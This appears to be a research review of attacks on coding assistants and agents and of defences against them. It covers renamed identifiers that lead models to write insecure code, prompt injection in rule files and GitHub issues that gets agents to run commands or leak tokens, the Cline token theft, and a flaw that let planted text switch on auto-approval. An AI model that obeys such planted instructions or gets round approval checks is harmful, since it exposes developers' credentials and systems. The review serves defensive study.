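In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to turn deliberately obscured JavaScript containing misleading names back into readable code. The misleading names survived in all 13 baseline runs. On one of the two programs, the model usually described an operation correctly in a comment but gave it the wrong name in the code. The study was small, its single author scored the results by hand, and it wasn't about security, but it suggests that a model can understand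 what code does and still be misled by its names.

Štorek and colleagues turned this into an attack called XOXO, in which someone with permission to edit a shared project renames things in it. The attack depends on the context that coding assistants gather automatically. The researchers surveyed seven assistants (GitHub Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine). All seven include code from the current file, all but Continue also use other files, and Copilot and Cody also use other projects. None of them includes information about who wrote which code, so the model treats a stranger's code the same as the programmer's own.

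The main experiments imitated such an assistant. Each prompt contained a programming task and three solved problems from the same test set, and the attacker could rename things in the solved problems' code. The prompt instructed the model to follow the existing naming style and reuse existing functions where possible, which encouraged it to draw on the altered code. The eight models tested included GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

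The search for effective names needs only queries. It tries changes one at a time and, if none works alone, combines those that lowered the model's confidence score the most. This relies on a pattern that the researchers found in open models, where two changes that each lower confidence tend to lower it further together:

confidence(both changes) ≤ min(confidence(first change), confidence(second change))

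When a model doesn't provide probabilities, as with Claude, the search tries one change after another. On ordinary programming tasks, using confidence raised the success rate on the open models by at most 8.8 percentage points, so a vendor that hides probabilities makes the attack only slightly harder.

### What XOXO achieved

On ordinary programming tasks where models had written correct code, XOXO made them write buggy code 84% of the time on average. It introduced a vulnerability in 52% of cases, counting only programs that still passed every functional test.

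The second figure comes from a very small test. The published percentages fit a set of 25 tasks, and the attack applies only to those that a model first solves correctly and securely. The attack's 50% success rate against GPT 4.1 would then be 6 tasks out of 12, and its 40% against Claude would be 4 out of 10. Attacks on these two models took more than 4,000 queries on average. Finding one name among thousands that changes the answer shows that the model's secure answers are fragile, but not that a typical renaming is dangerous. The attacker also has to guess what the victim will ask for and repeat the search for each new task.

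Štorek and colleagues argue that higher temperatures make the attack easier. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the vulnerability success rate on the most resistant model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder, rose from about 23% to 83%. But at a temperature of 1, the same prompt can produce different programs, and the search used more than 1,400 queries on average, so some of those successes might have happened by chance with the original names.

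In the three cases examined closely, the model wrote nothing obviously wrong but left out a safety check, which a reviewer is less likely to notice than a bad line of code. For instance, GPT 4.1's code no longer rejected line breaks in text that goes into a web page's headers, which can let an attacker tamper with the server's response.

They also tested XOXO on GitHub Copilot. After they renamed one variable in a web project, Copilot repeatedly wrote code with an SQL injection flaw where it had previously written a safe database query. Copilot's filter for vulnerable code didn't block the flawed code. GitHub has since fixed that case.

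### Names chosen for their meaning

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that requires neither permission to edit the victim's project nor a copy of the victim's setup. The attacker publishes a Python file in which only the names have changed. The attacker's coding agent picks names that make an insecure choice seem normal, tests them, and stops at the first set that produces the intended flaw, with a limit of ten rounds.

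The researchers tried this on six coding agents, all running the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. The table shows how often the finished code had the intended flaw.

| Agent | Random names | Neutral names | NameTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.7% | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code | 10.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Codex | 7.1% | 3.9% | 24.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 5.6% | 8.0% | 26.7% |
| Aider | 20.0% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
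| OpenHands | 10.4% | 1.3% | 23.4% |

With the original names, the rate was zero because the researchers had kept only files for which the agent never wrote the flaw in ten attempts, so neutral names are a fairer comparison. On average, neutral names led to the flaw 6.6% of the time, compared with 31.1% for NameTrap. XOXO's rate was 2.1% on the same targets. The meaning of the names therefore seems to matter a great deal.

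These rates cover only files for which the attacker's search succeeded. For OpenCode, ten models together produced only 67 usable files. The results also depended on the combination of agent and model. Gemma-4-31B wrote the intended flaw 75% of the time in OpenCode but 12% of the time in Codex. GPT-5.4-mini's rate ranged from 5% to 12% across three agents, and Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged from 9% to 40%.

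Files made with one model often worked on another. In tests of command injection, they produced the flaw at least once in 171 of 261 pairings of different models, though a single success is a weak standard. Adding a sentence that told the agent to avoid vulnerabilities lowered the average rate only slightly, from 22.3% to 19.2%.

### Screening the finished code

Scanning the poisoned files before an agent reads them doesn't work against NameTrap. Seven analysers found none of the targeted weaknesses in the OpenCode files, because the files don't contain any. Scanning the finished code looks much more effective, because Chang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Semgrep or the Python static analyser Bandit flagged the resulting code. Running both tools with the same settings would therefore catch every attack counted as successful in the study, but not flaws that both tools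 miss.

Screening did less well against planted comments. Munir and colleagues found that Bandit alone missed 79% of the vulnerable programs, and a tool that traces untrusted input through the code missed 68%. The best single screen, the small language model Phi-3, missed 29%, or 32% when the researchers excluded its own verdicts from the reference labels. All three together missed between 22% and 26%. People didn't check the labels, so the count leaves out flaws that every detector missed. But Phi-3 is a weak reviewer by current standards. In Yan and colleagues' study of poisoned models, GPT-5 mini found about 95% of a set of disguised flaws.

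Del Orbe and colleagues checked both the prompt and the generated code. The two checks together caught 89.1% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, and took about half a second. But the prompt check looks for the same kinds of phrases that the researchers used in their attacks, so an attacker who used different wording would probably get past it more often.

### Marking where text came from

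A more direct approach is spotlighting, in which the software around the model marks untrusted passages and tells the model to treat them as data. This doesn't require access to the weights, so it can work with closed models. Munir and colleagues recommend this kind of defence but didn't test it.

But models don't reliably follow such marks. Chat interfaces already label text by role, giving system messages the most authority and tool results the least. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested whether presenting untrusted text as a tool result would make it less influential. Seven models graded answers while an automated attacker tried to manipulate the grades. The tool label made the attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one. It had no clear effect in the other 30.

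A plain warning sometimes worked much better. When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers, a warning in the system message cut the attack's success rate from 43% to 2%. With both the warning and the tool label, the rate was 63%. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn in training to treat tool results as reliable facts. The exact rates may not carry over from grading to writing code, but developers can't assume that a "least trusted" label makes text less influential.

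Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) suggest in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that these attacks work because models mistake planted text for the user's. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's hidden states which role it assigns to a piece of text. In four open models, text that sounded like a user's request registered mainly as user text even when it was labelled as tool output. The classifier readings also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 trials with a planted command, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

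Code comments may be an especially hard case, because an outsider's comment can read exactly like a colleague's. Accurate labels wouldn't fully solve the problem, because XOXO's attacker has permission to edit the project and would be correctly labeled a "trusted contributor".

### Training models to rank instructions

Model developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others, which is called an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI does this with four levels: system, developer, user and tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that the instructions at level i allow. Starting from the top level,

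Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

In other words, a lower-level instruction counts only if it is compatible with everything above it.

During training, an attacking model writes messages that conflict with a higher-level instruction, and a short program checks whether the model being trained still follows that instruction. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's score on OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions from 0.44 to 1.00, but its score on a public test rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. People who could keep refining their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks after the training, down from 36.2%. The model became slightly less useful in ordinary conversation.

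Guo and colleagues didn't test insecure code, and their rule might not prevent it. Suppose a user asks the model to finish a function, and a comment in an imported file contains an instruction to use an insecure method. The insecure version still finishes the function, so the two instructions don't conflict and the rule allows the model to follow the comment. The model would have to ignore the comment only if a higher-level instruction required secure code. Also, if the assistant pastes the whole file into the user's message, the comment gets the user's level of authority even though an outsider wrote it.

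Other training methods try to separate instructions from data more strictly. StruQ trains a model to receive them through separate channels, and SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that ignore planted instructions. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that instruction-hierarchy training requires access to the model, and that the markers StruQ uses to separate the channels may not work on models that haven't learned them. Customers of a closed model therefore have to rely on its vendor for this training. Strict separation could also make a coding assistant less useful, because programmers often write comments for the assistant to follow.

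None of this training addresses renaming, which involves no instruction. Štorek and colleagues tried retraining models on examples of their attack, but only with three small models that classify code, and the attack still succeeded at least 87% of the time. They also considered replacing all descriptive names with neutral ones before the model sees the code, but expected this to make its output worse. A poisoned file and a clean one would look nearly the same after such a replacement, so the NameTrap study's results with neutral names roughly suggest that the flaw would appear about 7% of the time instead of 31%. Neither study measured how much worse the code would be, so it's unclear whether the replacement would be worthwhile.

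## 2025 to 2026: Hidden instructions to coding agents

A planted comment that leads a model to write insecure code does no harm until someone accepts and runs the code. Coding agents remove that delay because they run commands themselves, often with credentials such as a token that lets them edit a repository. An agent that follows an outsider's instruction can leak a password or publish a package before anyone has looked at the code. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, argue that this makes prompt injection a system security problem as well as a model safety one.

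### What agents read, and who can write it

| What the agent reads | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests (proposed changes) and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | The project's own agents |
| README files | The project's maintainers | Visitors' agents |
| Rule files and skills, which tell agents how to work | Whoever publishes them online, or can edit them in a shared repository | The agents of developers who import them or open the repository |
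| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | Any agent connected to the tool |
| Tool results | Anyone whose text the tool fetches | The same |

Who can attack whom depends on where the instructions are placed. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that an attack in a README requires maintainers who are willing to harm their own visitors. Issues, by contrast, let outsiders write text that the maintainers' agents read. Many projects now have agents that label new issues, review pull requests or run inside the automated workflows that build and test the code. Anyone with an account can trigger some of these agents by opening an issue.

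Rule files and skills spread by copying. According to Liu and colleagues, publishing a skill takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. They cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 published skills. Tools usually connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each tool comes with a description of what it does. The agent reads that description as guidance, so a malicious publisher can put instructions in it, or add them after the user has approved the tool.

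### AIShellJack

The best-known laboratory figure, a success rate of up to 84%, comes from *Your AI, My Shell* by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They built a test system, AIShellJack, with 314 harmful instructions based on MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. They planted these one at a time in rule files for five open-source projects, then asked a coding editor to reorganise the project's code. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, using models current in May 2025, and allowed both editors to run commands without asking for approval.

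When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The table compares editors and models on one of the five projects.

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
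| Copilot, VS Code 1.102 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot, VS Code 1.102 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model was much easier to attack in Cursor than in Copilot, so its vulnerability depends on the software around it as well as its training.

An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if it didn't complete the harmful action. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of the successes by hand and found that 89.6% had fully carried out the action. At that rate, the highest success rate would fall from 84% to about 75%. Commands that only gather information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.6% for commands that send data out of it. The paper reports no runs with clean rule files for comparison. An agent might run some of the information-gathering commands during ordinary work, so the overall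 success rates are probably a little too high.

The developer's request had little effect on whether attacks succeeded. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, 15 to 19 succeeded for each of five requests, including some that never mentioned the rule file. The attacker's wording had a much larger effect, and with two of the alternative wordings at most one attack in 20 succeeded.

Turning off the agent's access to the terminal may not stop the attack, because the agent can still write harmful commands into the project's code. Liu and colleagues tested a version of the attack that asks the agent to do this, and the commands appeared in the code in 277 of 314 tests. They would run the next time the developer started the program.

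### Newer agents

The products in that study are well over a year old. *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026) tested newer agents on poisoned repositories. The attack was in a configuration file in one task, where the agent set up a project, and in a test file in another, where it ran the project's tests.

| Agent and model | Success, preparing the project | Success, running the tests |
|---|---|---|
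| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

These rates are mostly lower than AIShellJack's, but the attacks and tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much agents have improved. The surrounding software matters here too, as the attack in the test file succeeded against GPT-5.4 about four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. The agents rarely alerted anyone to that attack (2.5% to 10.3% of the time).

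*GitInject* (2026) reproduced eleven attacks on live automated GitHub workflows that use agents from four AI providers, according to Nakibly and Babo.

### The January 2026 review

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) reviewed 78 studies. They conclude that most of 18 published defences stop less than half of the attacks by a sophisticated attacker who adapts to the defence. They ran no experiments, and elsewhere they give the number of defences as 12.

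The clearest evidence in the review concerns six systems that try to detect planted instructions. In their reported results, at most 3% to 12% of attacks got through, but the figure rose to between 78% and 93% against adaptive attackers. Results from a fixed set of attacks are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work against someone who can keep trying.

Some of the review's other figures call for caution. It gives data theft as AIShellJack's most successful category, at 84%, and attempts to keep lasting access as the least successful, at 41%. The original averages are 55.6% for data theft, the lowest of any category, and 62.7% for lasting access. The review also reports that over 85% of attacks compromise at least one major platform. That figure counts a type of attack as successful if it works on a single product, so the success rate against any particular product could be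 much lower.

### Counting hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo made the first large count of instructions planted in real GitHub projects. Laboratory tests can't show how often this happens. They collected every public issue and pull request opened from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million, and added roughly 47.6 million items from an archive of earlier activity and comments, for a total of 142.7 million.

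Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub activity for 3,721 suspicious phrases and found mostly false alarms. After they removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, in 29 someone was reporting or discussing a vulnerability, and in 12 a programmer was testing a filter. A phrase search also misses attacks that are worded differently or written in other languages.

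They searched for concealment instead. GitHub shows people a formatted page, but an agent usually receives the raw text behind it. The raw text can include HTML comments, which the page never displays, so a maintainer and the maintainer's agent may be reading different documents. The count then went through four steps:

1. A program found hidden text in 4.9 million items, or 3.4%. Most of it was notes to people and markers from ordinary software.
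2. A fast language model picked out 34,448 items whose hidden text might be aimed at an AI agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of them.
3. A comparison with each project's own templates removed 7,890. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so the template's hidden text looks as if the author had put it there.
4. Reviewers examined each of the remaining 5,251 items and kept 2,281.

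The human review mattered most for attacks. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the items in the last step as attacks, but only 32 were. A project that relied on such a model to detect attacks would get about 30 false alarms for each real attack it detected. The review also found 11 attacks among items that the model had given a milder label.

### What people hide, and why

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. Under this definition, a project that gives hidden instructions to its own agent is only configuring it.

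| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting agents or making them identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attacks | 43 | 2% |

In the largest group, agents use hidden comments to keep shared notes. For example, one agent posts a marker to claim a task, and the others leave that task alone. This use grew from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests in four months, while attacks showed no clear trend.

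The projects' use of these markers could help future attackers, because anyone who can comment can type them. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in ten projects, that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They found no attack that copied a project's real markers, and they didn't examine whether the projects' software checks who posted a marker.

The 43 attacks amount to about one per 3.3 million items. Thirty-nine were in issues and four in pull requests. Nineteen were meant to steal the agent's credentials, 16 to use the agent for a side job, and eight to forge its verdict, for instance by making it pass an issue it should have stopped. Eleven of the side-job attacks were near-identical issues that one account opened in its own repositories to lure other people's agents, so there were well under 43 separate attackers.

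The other attacks involved more planning. Nineteen of the 43 were in repositories of six large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which means the attacker had studied the project's setup. Security researchers may have written some of the attacks, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo counted these six anyway because the services can receive real secrets.

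Few projects remove the attacks afterwards. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that looks through old issues can still read the attack.

READMEs were almost free of attacks, with four among the two million most-starred repositories. A scan of 250,000 new repositories found none.

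### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested each attack on five recent models, using a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attack targeted. The tools were imitations that recorded what the model tried to do without running anything. Four of the models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra) carried out none of the attacks. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight of the 43 (19%), one of them only in part. It followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict. Projects tend to choose small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue, so Luna, the most vulnerable of the five, is also a likely choice.

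None of the attacks worked once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. This was true almost by definition, because the census counted only attacks hidden in HTML comments, so removing the comments also removed the attacks. The result provides no evidence about instructions in visible text.

The zeros for the other four models are more informative, though each model gave only one response per attack. Even if the 43 attacks were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Some attacks that failed to expose the credentials also seem to have stopped the model from answering. Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Sonnet in 16, compared with six and four after the hidden text was removed. Returning no answer protects the credentials but leaves the issue unlabelled, so an attacker could use the same text to stop an agent from doing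 its job.

### How high success rates and rare attacks fit together

The laboratory studies and the census measure different things. The number of successful attacks to expect among N items is roughly

N × (share containing an attack) × (share of those that a capable agent reads) × (success rate once it reads them)

AIShellJack measured the last factor under conditions that favour the attacker, since the poisoned file was always available to the agent and no one had to approve its commands. The census measured the first factor, but nobody has measured the middle one, which depends on how many projects run agents with enough access to do damage. Even if every attack in the census had reached an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna, a 19% success rate would mean about one successful attack per 18 million items.

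AIShellJack put its attacks in rule files, but the census didn't examine rule files, source code or visible text. The census's figure of one in 3.3 million is therefore a lower bound for GitHub as a whole, and it doesn't measure how many published rule files are malicious. The models in the studies are also more than a year apart.

An average over all of GitHub also understates the risk to prominent projects. Google's Gemini CLI, a popular coding agent, received four of the 43 attacks between March and August 2026. Judging by GitHub's consecutive numbering, people opened about 7,300 items in its repository in that time, so roughly one in 2,000 was an attack, more than a thousand times the average rate. A single success may also be enough for an attacker who chooses the target well.

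### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the exposure to a workflow the company added on December 21, 2025, to sort incoming issues. The workflow ran Claude with shell access, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue.

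The sorting agent could read the repository but couldn't change its code, and it didn't have the publishing tokens. But it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which had the tokens. An attacker who got the agent to run commands could plant files in the cache and steal the tokens when the workflow loaded those files.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on January 1. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes his several unanswered attempts to reach the company before he published the details on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. But it deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials, and the exposed token still worked eight days later.

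The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Its only change was to also install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The harm was small only because the intruder chose to add harmless software.

The theft of the token and the unauthorised release are certain. The attacker likely used prompt injection to get the token, but this is less certain than LWN's headline implies. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3, and called the sorting agent the most obvious way in, though not a proven one. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* adds that archived records show that an outside account opened and closed a series of test issues on January 31.

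Khan had also tried the attack on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction every time. Newer Claude models followed none of the instructions in Nakibly and Babo's replay, but that result therefore does not guarantee that they would resist other attacks. Khan wrote the instruction for this particular workflow and put it in plain view in the issue's title, so the census would not have counted it and a filter for hidden text would not have removed it.

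### Removing hidden text

GitHub removes hidden characters, including HTML comments, before its Copilot cloud agent reads an issue or comment. This takes little effort, doesn't depend on a model's judgement and would have stopped every attack in the census's issues and pull requests. It would also disable the hidden markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing only the hidden text that outsiders write and keeping what the project's members and bots write. Software that acts on a marker should also check who posted it.

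Filtering at least ensures that people and agents read the same text, so an attacker has to write instructions where a maintainer can see them. But if an agent reacts within seconds of an issue being opened, the maintainer may see them too late.

### Narrow permissions

Limits on what an agent can do still help when the model follows a hidden instruction. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes several such limits. Only people with write access to a repository can assign tasks to the agent, the agent can add code only to its own branches, and a firewall restricts its internet access by default.

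Nakibly and Babo recommend that an agent that labels issues should be able to read issues and add labels, but should have no access to secrets and no shell unless it needs one. They also advise against using a model's verdict as the only check at a security gate, since an outsider can influence the verdict.

Read access can also be dangerous. *GitLost*, a 2026 demonstration by Levi at Noma Security, showed that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get GitHub's new Agentic Workflows to reveal data from its private repositories.

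Maloyan and Namiot recommend Meta's rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it can reach sensitive data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Cline's sorting agent had the first and third, and the shared cache gave it an indirect route to the second, which checking the agent's own permissions would not have revealed. Cline has since removed the agent, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens. It says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

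The evidence for such limits is promising but thinner than the evidence against detectors. Maloyan and Namiot cite Progent, a system that restricts each agent to a set of permitted actions and lowered attack success from 41.2% to 2.2%. They don't report how well it works against attackers who adapt to it. Limits also make agents less useful, since a coding agent without a shell can't run tests on its own work.

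### Human approval

AIShellJack's figures apply when the agent runs commands without asking for approval. Many developers work this way because constant requests are tiresome. If an agent asks too often, people start to agree without reading. Maloyan and Namiot suggest four permission levels to reduce this fatigue. The agent would read project files freely, log any changes it makes to them, ask before running commands or using the network, and have no access to credentials or system settings.

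Some flaws let attackers bypass developer approval. Liu and colleagues' 2026 article lists flaws in several products that let a malicious project run code before the developer saw any warning. In Cursor before version 2.3, some built-in shell commands ran even though the developer had not allowed them. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in Copilot that let planted text turn on automatic approval by changing the editor's settings. Microsoft patched it in August 2025.

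A person can also approve the result instead of each step. According to Microsoft, workflows on the Copilot agent's code wait until someone with write access allows them to run, and whoever requested the work can't approve the agent's pull request. These checks protect the code but don't undo anything the agent has already sent elsewhere. Cline required a maintainer's approval for its production releases, but the tokens in its nightly workflow could publish to the same place without that approval.

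## 2025 to 2026: Steering models toward secure code, and testing whether it holds

Protective steering tries to make a model write safer code, whereas filters and narrow permissions limit the harm when its output goes wrong. A customer with query access can change only the prompt, while someone who runs the model can also change its activations or weights. SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) showed that learned vectors can make a model write secure code far more often. Newer methods are simpler or need less computation, but some reported gains shrink when the same test also checks whether the code works.

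### Improving the prompt

Asking small models for secure code often makes their code less likely to work. When Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, put a comment stressing security above each task, the share of StarCoder2-7B's programs that worked fell from 73% to 20%. Its measured security rate rose to 82%, but models given this comment often wrote only more comments, which contain no flaws for an analyser to find. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of pitfalls to avoid. Its code was correct less often for all five weaknesses they tested, by 4 to 43 percentage points.

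Larger models do better, but asking them for secure code still does not reliably prevent flaws. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when the prompt asked for secure production code and named the relevant weaknesses, 23% of the programs had a flaw, and 12.7% had a flaw but passed their unit tests. The 250 prompts described ordinary Python tasks, but the researchers had kept only prompts that had already led to flawed code, so 23% is not the models' general failure rate.

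Two systems search for better prompts automatically. PromSec does this separately for each task. As Tessa and colleagues describe it, PromSec asks GPT-3.5 Turbo for a program and scans the code for weaknesses. If the scanner finds one, a second neural network repairs the code, and PromSec derives a new prompt from the repaired version. It repeats the process with the new prompt until the scanner finds nothing or PromSec reaches its limit on rounds.

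SecureForge does the work in advance and produces one system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request:

1. A language model turns examples from the CWE catalogue into ordinary coding tasks and removes any mention of vulnerabilities. The target model attempts each task, and the static analyser Semgrep picks out the tasks that lead to flawed code.
2. A language model rewords these tasks again and again to get a wider variety. If p(x) is the share of flawed answers to task x, SecureForge accepts a rewording x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)) and otherwise keeps x. A rewording that halves the failure rate has an even chance of surviving, so the collection spreads out but stays close to tasks that cause trouble.
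3. GPT-5.4 reads the failures, with the weaknesses and line numbers that Semgrep reported, and suggests changes to the system prompt. SecureForge tests the new versions and builds on the best ones.

On tasks held back from this process, the finished prompts lowered the vulnerability rate by up to 48% in relative terms, while about as many programs passed their tests as before. The improvement was fairly uniform across vulnerability types, except for code injection and missing authentication. The prompts also helped on 203 tasks taken from real sessions with coding agents, where the share of programs that were both secure and working rose by up to 13.5%. A prompt made for one model may not suit another, so each model needs its own search. Einstein and colleagues put the cost at about $150, but their figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million come to $750.

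The main weakness is that Semgrep both guided the search and checked the result, so the prompts may partly have led the models to avoid whatever Semgrep flags. A team could instead use an ordinary prompt, run Semgrep on every answer and ask the model to try again. Einstein and colleagues tested this too, and their prompt left fewer flagged programs after a few retries than the ordinary prompts did after 30. Their prompt therefore saves retries, but it's unclear how much it helps with flaws that Semgrep misses.

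### Adding a vector to the activations

Someone who runs the model can steer it without changing the prompt. The method records the model's activations at one layer on secure and vulnerable versions of the same programs, then subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(secure) − mean(vulnerable)

While the model writes new code, the software around it changes each activation a at that layer to

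a + αv

A positive strength α steers the model toward secure code, and a negative α steers it away. Unlike SVEN's prefixes, this vector is computed by averaging and needs no training.

In an example with invented numbers and two-dimensional activations, two secure programs give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Two vulnerable programs give (1, 2) and (1, 4), with a mean of (1, 3). The vector is v = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1).

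Now suppose the model is about to write the database call in the customer lookup, and its activation is (2, 3). Suppose also that for an activation (x, y), the later layers give the safe token a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(x − y)).

| Strength α | Activation after steering | Probability of the safe token |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 4) | under 1% |
| 0 | (2, 3) | 27% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | 73% |
| 1 | (5, 2) | 95% |

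Steering also changed the second number, from 3 to 2 at full strength. If later layers use that number for something else, such as tracking which variables exist, the safer program may no longer run. A larger α makes this more likely. A real model's activation has thousands of dimensions, so researchers have to measure the side effects by experiment.

### What one security vector achieved

Wendlinger and colleagues call their version SCS-Code. They showed a model a secure and an insecure version of the same program, labelled A and B, and recorded the activation at the answer letter. Fifty pairs were enough for a stable vector. They added this vector at the layer where it most often changed the model's choice between A and B, which was near the middle of the network in Llama 3.1 8B.

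They tested the vectors on CodeGuard+, a benchmark from Fu and colleagues that checks each program for both security and correct function. The figures below are for a model's first attempt at each of 91 tasks in Python and C/C++.

| Model | Secure and working, α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Working, α = 0 | Working, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
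| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 75.9% | 78.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% | 73.2% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% | 68.1% | 65.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 73.0% | 72.9% |

Every model improved, by 0.9 to 7.5 points, and only CodeLlama produced much less working code. The gains are modest, but the method adds almost no computation. The vectors came from Python code alone but also helped on a second benchmark, CWEval, which covers five languages. Its tasks are harder, and even with steering only 17% to 20% of programs were both secure and working.

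Wendlinger and colleagues also conclude that models are often "aware" of a flaw while they write it, because the activations on insecure tokens tend to point away from v. A researcher can therefore use the activations to tell secure code from insecure code, but the model may not use that information when it chooses the next token. Yan and Yao found evidence that models don't always use information that can be read from their activations.

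### A second vector for working code

Yan and Yao studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. They ranked 256 heads by how well each head's output distinguished secure from vulnerable code, and then by how much switching off each head affected the model's preference for the secure version. The two rankings were essentially unrelated. Steering the heads that affected the preference reduced vulnerabilities more, on average, than steering the heads that best distinguished secure from vulnerable code.

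But a security vector alone often damaged the code. Yan and Yao therefore added a second vector, which they got by subtracting the average for secure programs that failed from the average for secure programs that worked. Each vector goes to the heads that matter most for its own purpose and has its own strength. They call the combination DuoSteer. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Weakness | Vulnerable: unsteered | Security vector | Both vectors | Correct: unsteered | Security vector | Both vectors |
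|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 27.1% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 17.6% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 9.8% | 27.5% |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 64.7% | 19.6% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 54.9% | 94.1% |

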